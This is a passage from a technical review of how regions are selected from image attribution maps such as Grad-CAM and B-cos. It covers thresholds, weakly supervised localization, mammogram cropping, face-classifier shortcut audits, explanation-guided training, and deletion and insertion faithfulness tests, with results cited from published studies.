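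### Selection in the two-channel example

The difference between the map's total and the network's arithmetic can change which regions the rule selects. In the two-channel example with one fully connected layer, Grad-CAM produces [[4, 0], [1, 2]], while the true contributions are [[4, 3], [4, −2]]. With each cell as one patch and τ = 0.8, the rule selects the following patches.

| Map | Positive total | Order of selection | Cells kept |
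|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 7 | 4 (57%), then 2 (86%) | Top left, bottom right |
| True contributions | 11 | 4 (36%), 4 (73%), then 3 (100%) | Top left, bottom left, top right |

Grad-CAM selects two cells, including the bottom right cell, which is the only one that counted against the class. It leaves out two cells that contributed 4 and 3. The selected cells hold 86% of the map's total, but they contributed only 4 − 2 = 2 of the score of 9 without the bias, or 22%. Selecting by the true contributions keeps every cell except the bottom right. Those three cells contributed 11, which exceeds the score of 9 because the bottom right cell subtracted 2.

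If the same feature maps feed an average-pooling network with weights of 4 and −4, the Grad-CAM selection is correct. The contributions are then [[4, −3], [1, 2]], so the top left and bottom right cells hold 6 of the 7 units of positive evidence. Thresholding can't correct an error in the map, and the resulting percentage looks equally precise for both networks.

### How concentrated the maps are

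The fewer patches a map needs to reach a given τ, the more concentrated it is. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar measure for video classifiers, where each cell is one patch in one frame. It ranks the cells by the absolute value of their scores and finds the smallest fraction that holds half of the total. READ is also the name of the paper's attribution method, which is for networks that process a video as a sequence and update a running summary after each patch. MambaLRP is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for the same kind of network, and Layer-CAM is a relative of Grad-CAM.

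| Method | Something-Something v2 (%) | Kinetics-400 (%) | COIN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| READ | 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| MambaLRP | 6.6 | 8.6 | 7.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 10.8 | 12.2 | 11.3 |
| Layer-CAM | 17.6 | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| Random scores | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.3 |

The three columns are collections of video clips. A clip of 16 frames has 3,136 cells, so on Something-Something v2, half of the attribution is in about 60 cells with READ and about 550 with Layer-CAM. The same threshold can therefore select about nine times as many regions with one method as with another. Trędowicz and colleagues didn't test Grad-CAM or B-cos maps, and they used absolute values, so the figures don't translate directly into a threshold on positive scores.

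They warn that concentration doesn't establish faithfulness, and their own results support this. MambaLRP needed about three times as many cells as READ to reach half of the total importance, yet it did better in tests that removed and restored the highest-ranked cells (0.47 against 0.39 on Something-Something v2). Some of READ's concentration comes from processing after the attribution step. READ keeps only the 96 most heavily weighted channels in each block of the network and suppresses cells whose contributions largely cancel. Weakening that suppression improved most results when the researchers masked regions with an average colour, but worsened most of the spatial results when they deleted the patches from the sequence. The number of cells a threshold selects therefore depends partly on settings that have no single best value.

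The random map is a useful baseline. If its scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top fraction p of them holds a share of 1 − (1 − p)² of the total. This share reaches one half at p = 0.293, the figure in the table, and 0.8 at p = 0.55, so a threshold of 0.8 would keep about 108 of 196 patches from a map that contains no information. Signed noise can produce a selection that leaves out three quarters of the image. If patch scores follow a normal distribution around zero, setting the negative ones to zero and applying τ = 0.8 keeps only about 49 of the 196 patches.

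### Published values of τ

No published system seems to apply a cumulative cut-off to Grad-CAM or B-cos maps of images, so τ has no established value and no one has tested how sensitive the results are to it. The closest match is the rule for selecting nodes in B-cos graph networks. *COMIX* (Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues, 2025) also selects parts of a B-cos explanation, but it uses a fixed number of features for each class, chosen by how much information each feature carries about the class in the training images. It then traces each feature to a region of the picture.

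Anyone who uses the cumulative rule therefore has to test several thresholds. The effect of changing the threshold depends on how much importance the patches just below the cut-off hold. Raising τ by 0.1 adds about five patches if each of the next ones holds 2% of the total, but about 100 if each holds 0.1%. Shares get smaller further down the ranking, so the selection is usually most sensitive at high values of τ. Plotting cumulative importance against the number of patches, as Trędowicz and colleagues do for their video maps, shows where the curve flattens and small changes in τ start to add many patches.

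When comparing two attribution methods, keeping the same number of patches for each is fairer than using the same τ. With the same τ, the method with the more diffuse map keeps more of the image, which favours it in any test of whether the chosen regions suffice for the prediction. Trędowicz and colleagues avoid this in their visual comparison by keeping one sixteenth of the cells for every method.

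## What the chosen regions are used for

A box around an object, or a crop for a second network, only has to be in the right place. If someone shows a region to people as evidence, or trains a network to rely on it, the map also has to reflect what the network's output depends on. These two requirements can conflict, because a faithful map of a classifier that relies on the background gives a poor box around the object.

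### Boxes without box labels

Drawing boxes by hand is expensive, so researchers try to locate objects with classifiers trained only on class labels, a task called weakly supervised object localization. Selvaraju and colleagues did this with Grad-CAM in three steps:

1. Classify the image and compute a map for each predicted class.
2. Keep the pixels that score at least 15% of the map's maximum.
3. Draw a box around the largest connected group of these pixels.

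In the ImageNet test, an answer is correct only if both the class and the box are right. Top-1 error is based on only the highest-scoring class, while top-5 error allows five guesses.

| Method, on VGG-16 | Top-1 localization error (%) | Top-5 localization error (%) | Top-1 classification error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 56.51 | 46.41 | 30.38 |
| CAM, after retraining | 57.20 | 45.14 | 33.40 |
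| Plain gradients | 61.12 | 51.46 | 30.38 |
| c-MWP | 70.92 | 63.04 | 30.38 |

Grad-CAM's small top-1 lead over CAM comes from a more accurate classifier, not better boxes. Among the images with the right top class, Grad-CAM drew a correct box for 62% (43.49/69.62) and CAM for 64% (42.80/66.60).

Many papers use a cut-off of 20% instead of 15%. *Region-CAM* (2025), which introduces a newer kind of class activation map, uses 35% and reports that its results still depend on the cut-off.

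Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, show how a fixed cut-off can create an apparent improvement. Take a row of six cells in which the object fills the middle four. One method gives these scores, as percentages of the maximum:

2, 10, 100, 15, 12, 3.

A second method spreads the scores out:

5, 50, 100, 60, 40, 10.

Both methods' maps separate the object from the background perfectly and differ only in the scale of their scores. With a cut-off of 20%, the first method keeps one cell and the second keeps exactly the four correct cells, so the second looks much better. With a cut-off of 8%, the first method keeps the same four.

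Several methods published after CAM spread the map out by hiding or erasing parts of the image or its features during training. Papers had reported that such changes raised top-1 localization accuracy from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet and from 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB, a collection of bird photographs. Choe and colleagues retested five of these methods, each at its best threshold. They gave every method the same number of marked images for tuning its other settings, because earlier researchers had used different amounts of location data, sometimes from the test images.

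The table gives averages over three networks. For ImageNet and CUB, it shows the percentage of images with a correct box when the class is known. For OpenImages, which has exact outlines, it shows average pixel precision over all thresholds.

| Method | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 | 63.8 |
| HaS (hides random squares) | 63.4 | 70.7 | 57.8 | 64.0 |
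| CutMix (pastes in parts of other images) | 63.8 | 68.4 | 59.5 | 63.9 |
| ADL (drops the strongest features) | 62.1 | 70.8 | 58.2 | 63.7 |
| ACoL (erases the strongest features) | 62.1 | 68.2 | 58.4 | 62.9 |
| SPG (trains on masks from its own maps) | 63.5 | 66.0 | 58.6 | 62.7 |
| Network trained on the marked images | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 | 75.7 |
| Blob in the centre of every image | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 | 52.3 |

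The best of the five methods beat CAM by 0.2 points. Choe and colleagues later introduced a stricter measure that averages over three levels of required overlap and considers more than just the largest segment. Mucsányi and colleagues reproduce results for this measure in which CAM has the highest overall mean, 61.2, ahead of CutMix at 60.9.

Later work has done better, at least on bird images. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) reports 90.19% on the bird dataset CUB for TS-CAM, a version of CAM for vision transformers, against 70.40% for CAM on a ResNet-50. On ImageNet the difference is much smaller, 66.75% against 64.06%. Both the network and the map changed, so the gain can't be attributed to the map alone.

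The same paper shows that CAM's accuracy depends heavily on how the threshold is chosen. Accuracy on CUB fell by less than a percentage point when the researchers chose the threshold on separate images with correct boxes, but it fell from 69.89% to 27.97% when they chose it with boxes from selective search, an automatic method for proposing object regions.

A user who has a few marked images may not need an attribution map. In experiments by Choe and colleagues, a simple network trained on the marked images beat every map-based method with about ten images per class on ImageNet and five on CUB. On ImageNet, it overtook CAM at eight to ten images per class.

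Choe and colleagues also prove that a threshold can't always separate the object from the background, even if the scores perfectly measure how strongly each part of the image predicts the class. It works only if every part of the object predicts the class at least as strongly as every part of the background. For example, water may predict "duck" better than a duck's feet do, so any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water. They suggest adding training images of water without ducks, which changes what the classifier learns.

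A wrong box is at least easy to detect, because anyone can compare it with the picture.

### Crops for a second network

Mammograms have around ten million pixels, about 100 times as many as a typical benchmark photograph, and a lesion may cover less than 1% of them. Networks often shrink the image to fit it into memory, which makes their maps too coarse to outline the lesion. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Weakly-supervised High-resolution Segmentation of Mammography Images for Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, use a coarse map to decide where to look more closely. Their system, GLAM, works as follows:

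1. A first network processes the whole mammogram. It predicts whether malignant and benign lesions are present and produces a coarse map for each.
2. The system rescales both maps to run from 0 to 1, adds them and selects the window of 512 × 512 pixels with the largest sum. To select another window, it sets the scores inside the first one to zero and repeats the search.
3. A second network produces a finer map inside each selected window.
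4. The system averages the coarse and fine maps.

The first network computes the coarse map directly, without Grad-CAM, and averages the map's highest values to get the class prediction. Neither network's training objective requires outlines drawn by radiologists, although the researchers used some to tune the system and select the best versions. Liu and colleagues argue that training on outlines could teach a network to ignore lesions that radiologists can't see.

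GLAM was trained and tested on a data set of about a million mammograms. Its maps were scored with the Dice coefficient, which runs from 0 for no overlap with the radiologists' outlines to 1 for a perfect match. GLAM scored 0.390 for malignant lesions and 0.335 for benign ones. CAM scored 0.250 and 0.207, and a network trained on outlines scored 0.504 and 0.412. The scores varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of about 0.25 for GLAM.

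The main danger is placing a window in the wrong part of the image. Liu and colleagues found that none of the first three windows contained a lesion in 6 of 75 validation images with malignant lesions (8%) and 40 of 300 with benign ones (13%). The finished system uses only one window, so with the same coarse map it would miss the lesions in at least as many images.

The second network can't correct such a mistake, because it never receives the pixels that show the lesion. Averaging its map with the coarse one reduces the resulting error. Using three windows helped with some images but made the outlines worse for most, because the extra windows led to more false alarms. A window can also be in the right place but too small, so the fine map covers only part of the lesion.

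GLAM's first network alone predicts the class, so a wrongly chosen window can make the outline wrong but does not affect the diagnosis. That network's AUC for malignant lesions (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.882, close to the CAM network's 0.894. The second network reached only 0.747 when the researchers trained it separately.

Cropping therefore requires the map to include the lesion almost every time, even if the map doesn't explain the first network's prediction. Too much healthy tissue in a window reduces precision somewhat, but missing the lesion is worse because it removes the lesion from the second network's input. This favours selecting more windows when the scores are spread out, though Liu and colleagues compared only fixed numbers.

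### Regions shown to people as evidence

A single heatmap may not show what a network generally relies on. *FaceX* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a gender classifier that relies on lipstick. Its Grad-CAM maps for six random photographs highlighted the mouth inconsistently, and even a highlighted mouth wouldn't have shown that lipstick was the reason.

FaceX combines the Grad-CAM maps of a whole test set. It divides each face into 19 regions, such as hair, upper lip and eyeglasses, and averages the scores inside each region. It then averages each region's score over the images that contain that region and colours a standard drawing of a face with the results.

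To show what the network responded to inside a region, FaceX also cuts the photographs into square patches. For each patch, it adds up the scores that fall inside the region, then displays the patches with the highest sums in the test set. For a classifier that used smiles as a shortcut, these patches showed smiles. When Sarridis and colleagues trained a gender classifier on data in which gender and race were closely linked, the drawing highlighted the skin, and the patches showed mostly dark skin, which the drawing alone couldn't have revealed.

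To test FaceX, the researchers planted shortcuts in classifiers by selecting training photographs in which one attribute, such as lipstick, matched the person's gender or age group 99% of the time. They then checked how highly FaceX ranked the corresponding region. Over 12 classifiers, the region's average rank was 2.25, and it ranked first in six.

The worst case was a gender classifier with eyeglasses as the shortcut. The glasses ranked sixth, behind regions such as the eyes, eyebrows and nose. Sarridis and colleagues suggest the classifier had too few training photographs with glasses. Grad-CAM's coarse grid could also be responsible, since one cell can cover both a thin frame and the skin around it.

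When two attributes were linked to the label, the higher-ranked of the two regions had an average rank of 1.25 and the other only 6.67. A network doesn't necessarily use both planted shortcuts. It may need only the easier one, so the low rank could be correct, but FaceX could also have missed a shortcut the network did use. Sarridis and colleagues acknowledge that they had no ground truth for what the classifiers relied on.

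This use requires a map that shows which features the network relied on. A box around the mouth would locate it correctly whether the classifier used lipstick, a smile or neither. If the map is wrong, an auditor may remove a harmless cue and leave the real shortcut in place. Averaging over many photographs reduces random errors but not errors that the attribution method makes every time. The displayed patches are the most extreme ones, so they may not be typical. The researchers didn't test whether people drew the right conclusions from them.

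COMiX, which Sivaprasad and colleagues built on B-cos networks, makes the comparison with examples part of the prediction:

1. Compute the features in the last layer of a B-cos network for the new image.
2. Find the training image with the most similar features overall and take its label as a provisional class.
3. Select the features that carry the most information about that class.
4. For each selected feature, find the training images with the closest value. Each of these images votes for its own label, and the label with the most votes is the prediction.
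5. Display the B-cos map of each feature on the new image beside its map on the matching training images.

The viewer sees, for example, which part of a cat matched which part of a cat in a training image. The displayed training images contributed votes to the prediction, unlike the patches in FaceX.

The extra step usually reduces accuracy. With a B-cos vision transformer, COMiX scored 74.3% on ImageNet, compared with 77.8% for the B-cos network alone and 78.9% for a standard transformer. On CUB, it scored 74.1%, compared with 79.2% for the B-cos network, but on photographs of cars it was slightly more accurate than the B-cos network.

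Sivaprasad and colleagues prove that two images with the same explanation must get the same prediction, but the proof assumes that every vote agrees with the provisional class. This assumption fails in one of their examples, where COMiX correctly identified a Bombay cat from eight training images, one of which showed a boxer dog.

The network also never checks whether two matching regions look alike, though showing them as a pair can suggest that it does. Each match depends only on the value of one feature, which is a sum of contributions from the whole image. A value of 3 could come from one distinctive ear in the new image and from several weakly matching patches of fur in the training image. The B-cos maps show where each value came from.

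### Training a network to use marked regions

An attribution map can also become part of the training objective. People mark the regions that a network should use, and training then penalises the network when its map highlights other places. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, call this model guidance. The total loss is

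L = L_class + λ L_loc,

where L_class penalises wrong predictions, L_loc penalises a badly placed map, and λ sets the balance between them. The attribution method must be differentiable, so that training can adjust the network's weights to change the map.

They marked regions with boxes, which are cheaper than exact outlines but include some background. They compared four versions of L_loc:

- **L1** compares the map, rescaled to a maximum of 1, with a target of 1 everywhere inside the box and 0 outside.
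- **PPCE** (per-pixel cross-entropy) rewards high scores throughout the box and ignores everything outside it.
- **RRR\*** penalises the squares of the scores outside the box and ignores everything inside it.
- **Energy** is minus the energy precision, the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box.

The table applies them to three small maps of four pixels. The box contains the first two pixels, and lower values are better.

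| Pixel scores | L1 | PPCE | RRR* | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2, 2, 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.06 | −0.83 |
| 8, 2, 0, 0 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0 | −1 |
| 8, 8, 2, 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 | −0.89 |

The second map removes the score outside the box, so RRR* and Energy reach their best possible values. L1 and PPCE are lowest for the third map, which fills the box but keeps the score outside it. If the second pixel is background inside the box, the network can lower these two losses by using it.

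Rao and colleagues fine-tuned networks on PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014, another collection of everyday scenes. The Energy loss gave the best combination of classification accuracy and energy precision, while L1 gave the best overlap with the boxes, as expected from its target. When the researchers enlarged the training boxes by up to 50%, the results with L1 got worse, but those with Energy hardly changed.

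Guidance at the last layer worked for all the networks, but at the pixel level it worked best with B-cos maps. A guided B-cos ResNet-50 reached 71.7% energy precision and a 79.4% F1 score, while the best energy precision for a standard ResNet-50 was 55.8%, with an F1 score of 69.0%. Guidance with boxes on only 25 VOC images, 1% of the training set, raised energy precision by up to 23 points and lowered F1 by 0.3.

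Networks with better-placed maps were usually somewhat less accurate. Guidance discourages the network from using a person beside a bicycle as evidence for the bicycle, but that evidence is useful as long as the test images contain the same combinations as the training images.

The benefit should appear when those combinations change. In the training images of Waterbirds-100, an artificial data set, waterbirds always appear on water backgrounds and landbirds on land backgrounds. In the test set, both kinds of bird are equally likely to appear on either background. Rao and colleagues guided B-cos networks with boxes for 1% of the training images. They also trained networks to classify the background instead of the bird, marking the area outside the box as the region to use.

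| Training | Bird task: waterbirds on land (%) | Bird task: all images (%) | Background task: waterbirds on land (%) | Background task: all images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 43.4 | 68.7 | 56.6 | 80.1 |
| Energy loss | 56.1 | 71.2 | 62.8 | 83.6 |
| L1 loss | 51.1 | 69.5 | 58.8 | 82.2 |

The unguided scores for waterbirds on land add up to 100% because an answer that follows the background is wrong in the first task and right in the second. The networks therefore followed the background more often than the bird. Guidance with the Energy loss improved the bird score by almost 13 points to 56.1%, which is not far above chance because the task has only two possible answers.

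The accuracy figures are better evidence than the improved maps, because training optimised the maps directly. A network's map could fall inside the box while the network still uses the background, since last-layer cells carry information from their surroundings and background pixels can change the weights that a B-cos network applies to the bird. Testing the network on birds with unusual backgrounds shows whether its behaviour changed too.

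A wrong box does more lasting harm in training than in the other uses, because it changes the network rather than the result for one picture. The reversed task shows that guidance can push a network towards the background as readily as towards the bird. If the people drawing the boxes choose the wrong region, training will push the network towards that region.

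## Do the chosen regions carry the prediction?

An attribution map describes one run of a network on one unchanged image. Someone who crops a picture to the highlighted region, or distrusts a diagnosis because the map highlights a metal token, also assumes that the output depends on what is in that region. People who hold the third view of when to trust a map accept this assumption only if the output changes when they change the region and run the network again.

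The same test works for Grad-CAM maps, B-cos maps and boxes drawn by hand, because it needs only the network's inputs and outputs. It also doesn't rely on anyone's opinion about which region should matter.

Its strongest advantage is that it can contradict a map whose arithmetic is correct. In the earlier two-layer B-cos example, the contribution map ranks the second input slightly higher, but setting the first input to zero lowers the output by 3.22, while setting the second to zero lowers it by only 2.63. The map divides up the output correctly, but its ranking is wrong about which input's removal lowers the output more.

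### Deletion, insertion and average drop

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed the two most common scores, deletion and insertion, in *RISE* (2018). The deletion test removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. The deletion score is the area under this curve, between 0 and 1. A low area is better because it means the probability fell early. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high area is better.

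Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues introduced average drop in *Grad-CAM++* (2018). It needs only one altered version of each image, made by multiplying the image by its map so that low-scoring pixels go dark. If Yᵢ is the class probability for the full image i and Oᵢ is the probability for the altered one, then over N images

average drop = (100/N) Σᵢ max(0, Yᵢ − Oᵢ) / Yᵢ.

A low percentage is better. Researchers often report it with the share of images for which the probability went up.

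The two-channel example with one fully connected layer shows how the curves work. Removing a cell means setting its value to zero in both feature maps, and the score excludes the bias. The score is 9 with all cells, 2 with only the two cells Grad-CAM selects, and 11 with only the three cells whose true contributions are positive. The table shows the score as cells are removed or added one at a time.

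| Cells ranked by | Removing cells | Deletion area | Adding cells | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 9, 5, 7, 3, 0 | 4.875 | 0, 4, 2, 6, 9 | 4.125 |
| True contributions | 9, 5, 1, −2, 0 | 2.125 | 0, 4, 8, 11, 9 | 6.875 |
| Random order, on average | 9, 6.75, 4.5, 2.25, 0 | 4.5 | 0, 2.25, 4.5, 6.75, 9 | 4.5 |

Grad-CAM does slightly worse than a random order on both tests. Removing its second choice, the bottom right cell, raises the score from 5 to 7.

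### Necessary and sufficient regions

A region is necessary if the output drops sharply without it, and sufficient if the output stays high when only that region remains. In the two-channel example these are equivalent, because the scores of any set of cells and of the remaining cells add up to 9. Whole networks aren't additive like this. If a photograph shows two apples and either one is enough for the class "apple", each apple is sufficient but not necessary. The wheels of a bicycle are each necessary but not sufficient if a network recognises the bicycle only when both wheels are visible.

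The early part of a deletion curve tests necessity, since most of the image is still there, while the early part of an insertion curve tests sufficiency. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) compared attribution methods on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and found that a method can do well on one test and badly on the other. Their own method, SEAMS, searches for a small region that preserves the output. LeGrad is a gradient-based method for transformers, and iGOS++ also searches for a mask.

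| Method | Class probability with only the top 10% of pixels (%) | Area when the top pixels go first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 74.2 | 39.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| iGOS++ | 42.8 | 27.4 |
| LeGrad | 26.0 | 23.2 |

Higher is better in the middle column and lower is better in the last. SEAMS is the best of the four at finding pixels that suffice for the prediction, and LeGrad is the worst. LeGrad is the best at finding pixels whose removal destroys the prediction, and SEAMS is third. So "faithfulness", as measured by removal, is at least two properties, and a paper that reports one score has tested only one of them.

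### Two tests of Grad-CAM with opposite results

In 2026, two groups ran deletion and insertion tests on Grad-CAM and got opposite results. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, studied 64 × 64 pixel maps of semiconductor wafers, on which faulty chips form patterns such as rings and scratches. They set removed pixels to zero, the value that marks the background outside the wafer.

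They used Grad-CAM for three of their networks. For ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, they used attention rollout, which estimates how much each patch contributes to the class token by multiplying attention weights across all layers. The table compares each map with a random order of pixels on 198 images.

| Network and map | Deletion, map | Deletion, random | Insertion, map | Insertion, random |
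|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.531 | 0.492 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.501 | 0.494 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.448 | 0.453 |
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.689 | 0.480 |

Grad-CAM on the ResNet did about as well as chance, and on the DenseNet its deletion score was worse. Attention rollout did far better, even though ViT-Tiny was the least accurate of the four classifiers.

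*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* used photographs of 224 × 224 pixels and replaced removed pixels with a blurred version. Over 200 images, Grad-CAM clearly beat a random order on both the deletion score (0.081 against 0.211) and the insertion score (0.888 against 0.605).

The most likely explanation is the size of the maps. The sign network's map has 14 × 14 cells. On the wafers, Swin-Tiny's last layer has only 2 × 2 cells, and a standard ResNet-18 or DenseNet-121 would shrink a 64-pixel image to the same size. A map with four values can show little more than which corner matters most. This is roughly what happened with the ResNet, whose map showed nearly the same patch in the upper left corner for wafers of all nine classes and had a rank correlation of 0.037 with the positions of the faulty chips.

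If that ResNet ends in average pooling and one fully connected layer, as standard ones do, its Grad-CAM map also gave the exact contributions of the four cells at the last layer. Those contributions would still be useless for choosing pixels, because each cell draws on a large part of the wafer. Averaging the sign-language maps down to 2 × 2 cells and repeating the deletion test would show how much of the difference comes from the grid size.

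Jia and colleagues favor another explanation, which is that a method does better when it uses the operations that pass information to the network's output, as rollout does with attention. Their main evidence is that Grad-CAM on ViT-Tiny, which has a 16 × 16 grid of patches, scored 0.492 on deletion, no better than chance. But they applied Grad-CAM to the last transformer layer, where it can produce a blank map if the network has a class token, as it did in their example. The test may therefore have ranked pixels using a blank map. Using tokens from an earlier layer would be a fairer test.

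Results on larger transformers also count against a general advantage for rollout. *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) compared Grad-CAM and rollout on four large transformers with ImageNet photographs, and Grad-CAM did better on both deletion and insertion on all four. On ViT-L/16, for example, Grad-CAM scored 48.99 on deletion and rollout 67.69 (as percentages, lower is better). Rollout produces the same map whichever class the user asks about, which may matter less on a wafer with one defect than in a photograph with several objects.

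Deletion scores also depend on the class. On wafers without a defect pattern, they were high for every network, from 0.593 for ViT-Tiny to 0.873 for the DenseNet, because these images have no pattern to remove. Excluding those wafers improved all the scores but did not change the order of the networks.

In the sign-language study, Grad-CAM had an average drop of 53.71% in class probability, despite its excellent insertion score. Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights individual cells and produced smaller highlighted areas here, had an average drop of 97.40%, although its deletion score of 0.110 was nearly as good as Grad-CAM's. The researchers conclude that the smaller areas leave out evidence the network uses. They may be right, but the average-drop test darkens the rest of the photograph, whereas the deletion test uses blurring, so the network may be reacting partly to the darkness.

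### The objection from unnatural images

That last doubt applies to all these tests, because removing a region from an image means putting something else there, and the network may react to the unfamiliar filling rather than to the loss of evidence. Deletion can also add evidence. In a second experiment, Jia and colleagues trained networks to tell good products from defective ones. The deletion scores for defective products were mostly high, possibly because a blanked-out patch on leather also looks like a defect.

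The choice of fill for removed pixels can change how maps rank. When Jia and colleagues blurred the removed pixels in their wafer images instead of setting them to zero, attention rollout's deletion score went from 0.221 to 0.693, and the method dropped from first place to third of four. Grad-CAM on the ResNet came first with 0.559. The researchers note that blurring a small cluster of faulty chips may leave enough of it for the network to recognise, which penalises a map that picks out the cluster precisely. They didn't report a score for removing pixels in random order with blurring, so it is unclear whether any of the maps beat chance.

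Trędowicz and colleagues kept the pixels that SEAMS had selected and measured how the class probability depended on what replaced the rest of the picture. Averaged over ten images, the probability was 0.682 with grey and 0.934 with a strongly blurred copy of the picture. For a photograph of a spaniel, it was 0.341 with grey and 0.932 with the blurred copy, while for a carousel it hardly changed (0.967 and 0.968).

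SEAMS searched for these regions with their surroundings blurred, so the higher figure comes from the conditions it was designed for. The spaniel's region was sufficient only with the rough colours and shapes that remain after blurring. A claim that a region "carries" a prediction is therefore incomplete without a description of what surrounded the region in the test.

### Three replies

The simplest reply is to use a more natural fill, such as one that estimates each removed pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise. But this can restore the evidence that the test was meant to remove. Using such a fill, Trędowicz and colleagues kept a random 10% of the pixels, scattered over the image, and a small transformer still gave the right class an average probability of 51.6%. SEAMS regions of the same size reached 58.8%, and a solid box in the centre reached 13.5%. The scattered pixels did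 well because interpolation could rebuild much of the picture from them. Tests with this fill therefore need a random baseline that is as scattered as the map.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019) proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). It deletes the highest-scoring pixels from both the training and the test images, trains a new network on what is left and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with deleted pixels, a loss of accuracy should mean that the deletion removed useful information. Several popular methods, including plain gradients and integrated gradients, did no better than random deletion on this test. Hartley and colleagues' retraining experiment, in which single pixels lost their advantage over superpixels, relies on the same reasoning.

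ROAR takes a lot of computation, since every method and every share of deleted pixels needs its own trained networks. It tests whether regions contain information about the label, but gives much weaker evidence about what one particular network used, because a new network can learn to use evidence that the old one ignored. If a classifier relies on an apple's stalk and someone deletes the stalk from every photograph, a new classifier will learn the skin and the shape. Its accuracy may barely fall, even though the original map was right about the original classifier. The outline of the deleted area can also give away the class, since a bicycle-shaped hole is a good clue that the picture shows a bicycle.

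A third group of methods changes the network's internal activations instead of the pixels. Izadi and colleagues do this for vision transformers with a method they call CAAP:

1. Run the network on the real image and on a blank one, and store the activations of both.
2. Choose a patch and its immediate neighbours.
3. In the run for the blank image, replace these patches' activations with the ones from the real image, from the beginning of the network to about two thirds of the way through.
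4. Let the class token pass through the layers and read off the score for the class. This is the patch's attribution score.
5. Repeat for every patch.

They argue that deleting pixels underrates evidence that several patches share, because removing any one patch changes little. Inserting a single raw patch into a blank image instead removes the context that gave the patch its meaning. Activations from the real image already include that context.

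This is a test of sufficiency. Its main weakness is that a patch's activations may contain information that attention has brought in from elsewhere, so a high score doesn't prove that the pixels in that patch were enough. Izadi and colleagues stop at two thirds of the layers because they found that later layers mix in more of the background. The altered run is also unnatural, because no real image produces activations that are partly blank and partly those of a cat.

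CAAP had the best (lowest) deletion scores on all four large transformers, with 42.67 on ViT-L/16 against 48.99 for Grad-CAM. On DeiT3, one of the four, an input-times-gradient method did better on insertion (69.49 against 64.84 for CAAP). Izadi and colleagues set out to avoid the faults of deleting and restoring pixels, but they measured these results that way, so even a perfect method of their kind might not get a perfect score.

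### Removing pixels from a B-cos network

There is less evidence of this kind for B-cos maps. In *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* (2023), Böhle, Fritz and Schiele tested B-cos vision transformers by removing pixels in two orders, most important first and least important first, and comparing the two curves. A good map should produce a wide gap between them, and they report a wider gap for B-cos maps than for the post-hoc maps they tested. The gap is a sensible measure because holes in the image disturb both curves, so part of the disturbance cancels out. But the researchers designed the networks they tested, and the 2026 comparisons on wafers, hand signs and large transformers didn't include a B-cos network.

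The colour encoding in a B-cos network makes the fill unusually hard to choose. A black pixel is encoded as (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), so painting a region black replaces its evidence with different evidence. Setting all six channels to zero removes the region's contribution, but no real colour has that code, and it never appears in training. Mid-grey is a reasonable compromise because it has the shortest vector of any real colour. It is safest to try more than one fill and report the results for each.

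A B-cos map and a deletion test can rank regions somewhat differently even when the map has no errors and the deleted region is filled in perfectly, because removing one region changes the weights on the others.

### Searching for sufficient regions directly

A program can search directly for a region that preserves the prediction, rather than thresholding a map, which may not find one. The search is difficult because even an image divided into a 7 × 7 grid has 49 patches, which can form about 560 trillion different sets.

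In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2021) look for the smallest sets of patches that, with the rest of the image hidden, give at least 90% of the network's confidence on the full image. They use a beam search, which extends only the few most promising sets at each step. They arrange several of the resulting sets in a diagram called a structured attention graph, which also shows how the confidence falls as more patches are hidden. In their user study, people who saw these graphs better predicted how the network would respond to altered images than people who saw ordinary heatmaps.

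*Less is More* (2024) treats choosing regions as a submodular subset selection problem. A set function is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that a region adds no more value to a set than it would add to a smaller set inside that one. If adding a region also never lowers the value, then adding the region that raises it most at each step is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the highest value possible with that number of regions.

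A network's class score generally isn't submodular. If the network needs both wheels to recognise a bicycle, the score rises only when the second wheel is added. *Less is More* therefore builds its own function from four scores. One rewards regions whose features match the class on their own, and another rewards regions without which the image no longer matches it, so the method looks for regions that are both sufficient and necessary. The other two reward confident predictions and regions that differ from one another. The guarantee applies to this function, not to the class score.

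SEAMS gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1 instead of choosing between whole patches. It adjusts all the values gradually, keeping the class probability close to the original while penalising large masks. During the search, it fills the rest of the picture with a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the same image. For class probabilities on a small transformer, the average mask budget was about 1.7% of the image.

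### Several regions can be sufficient

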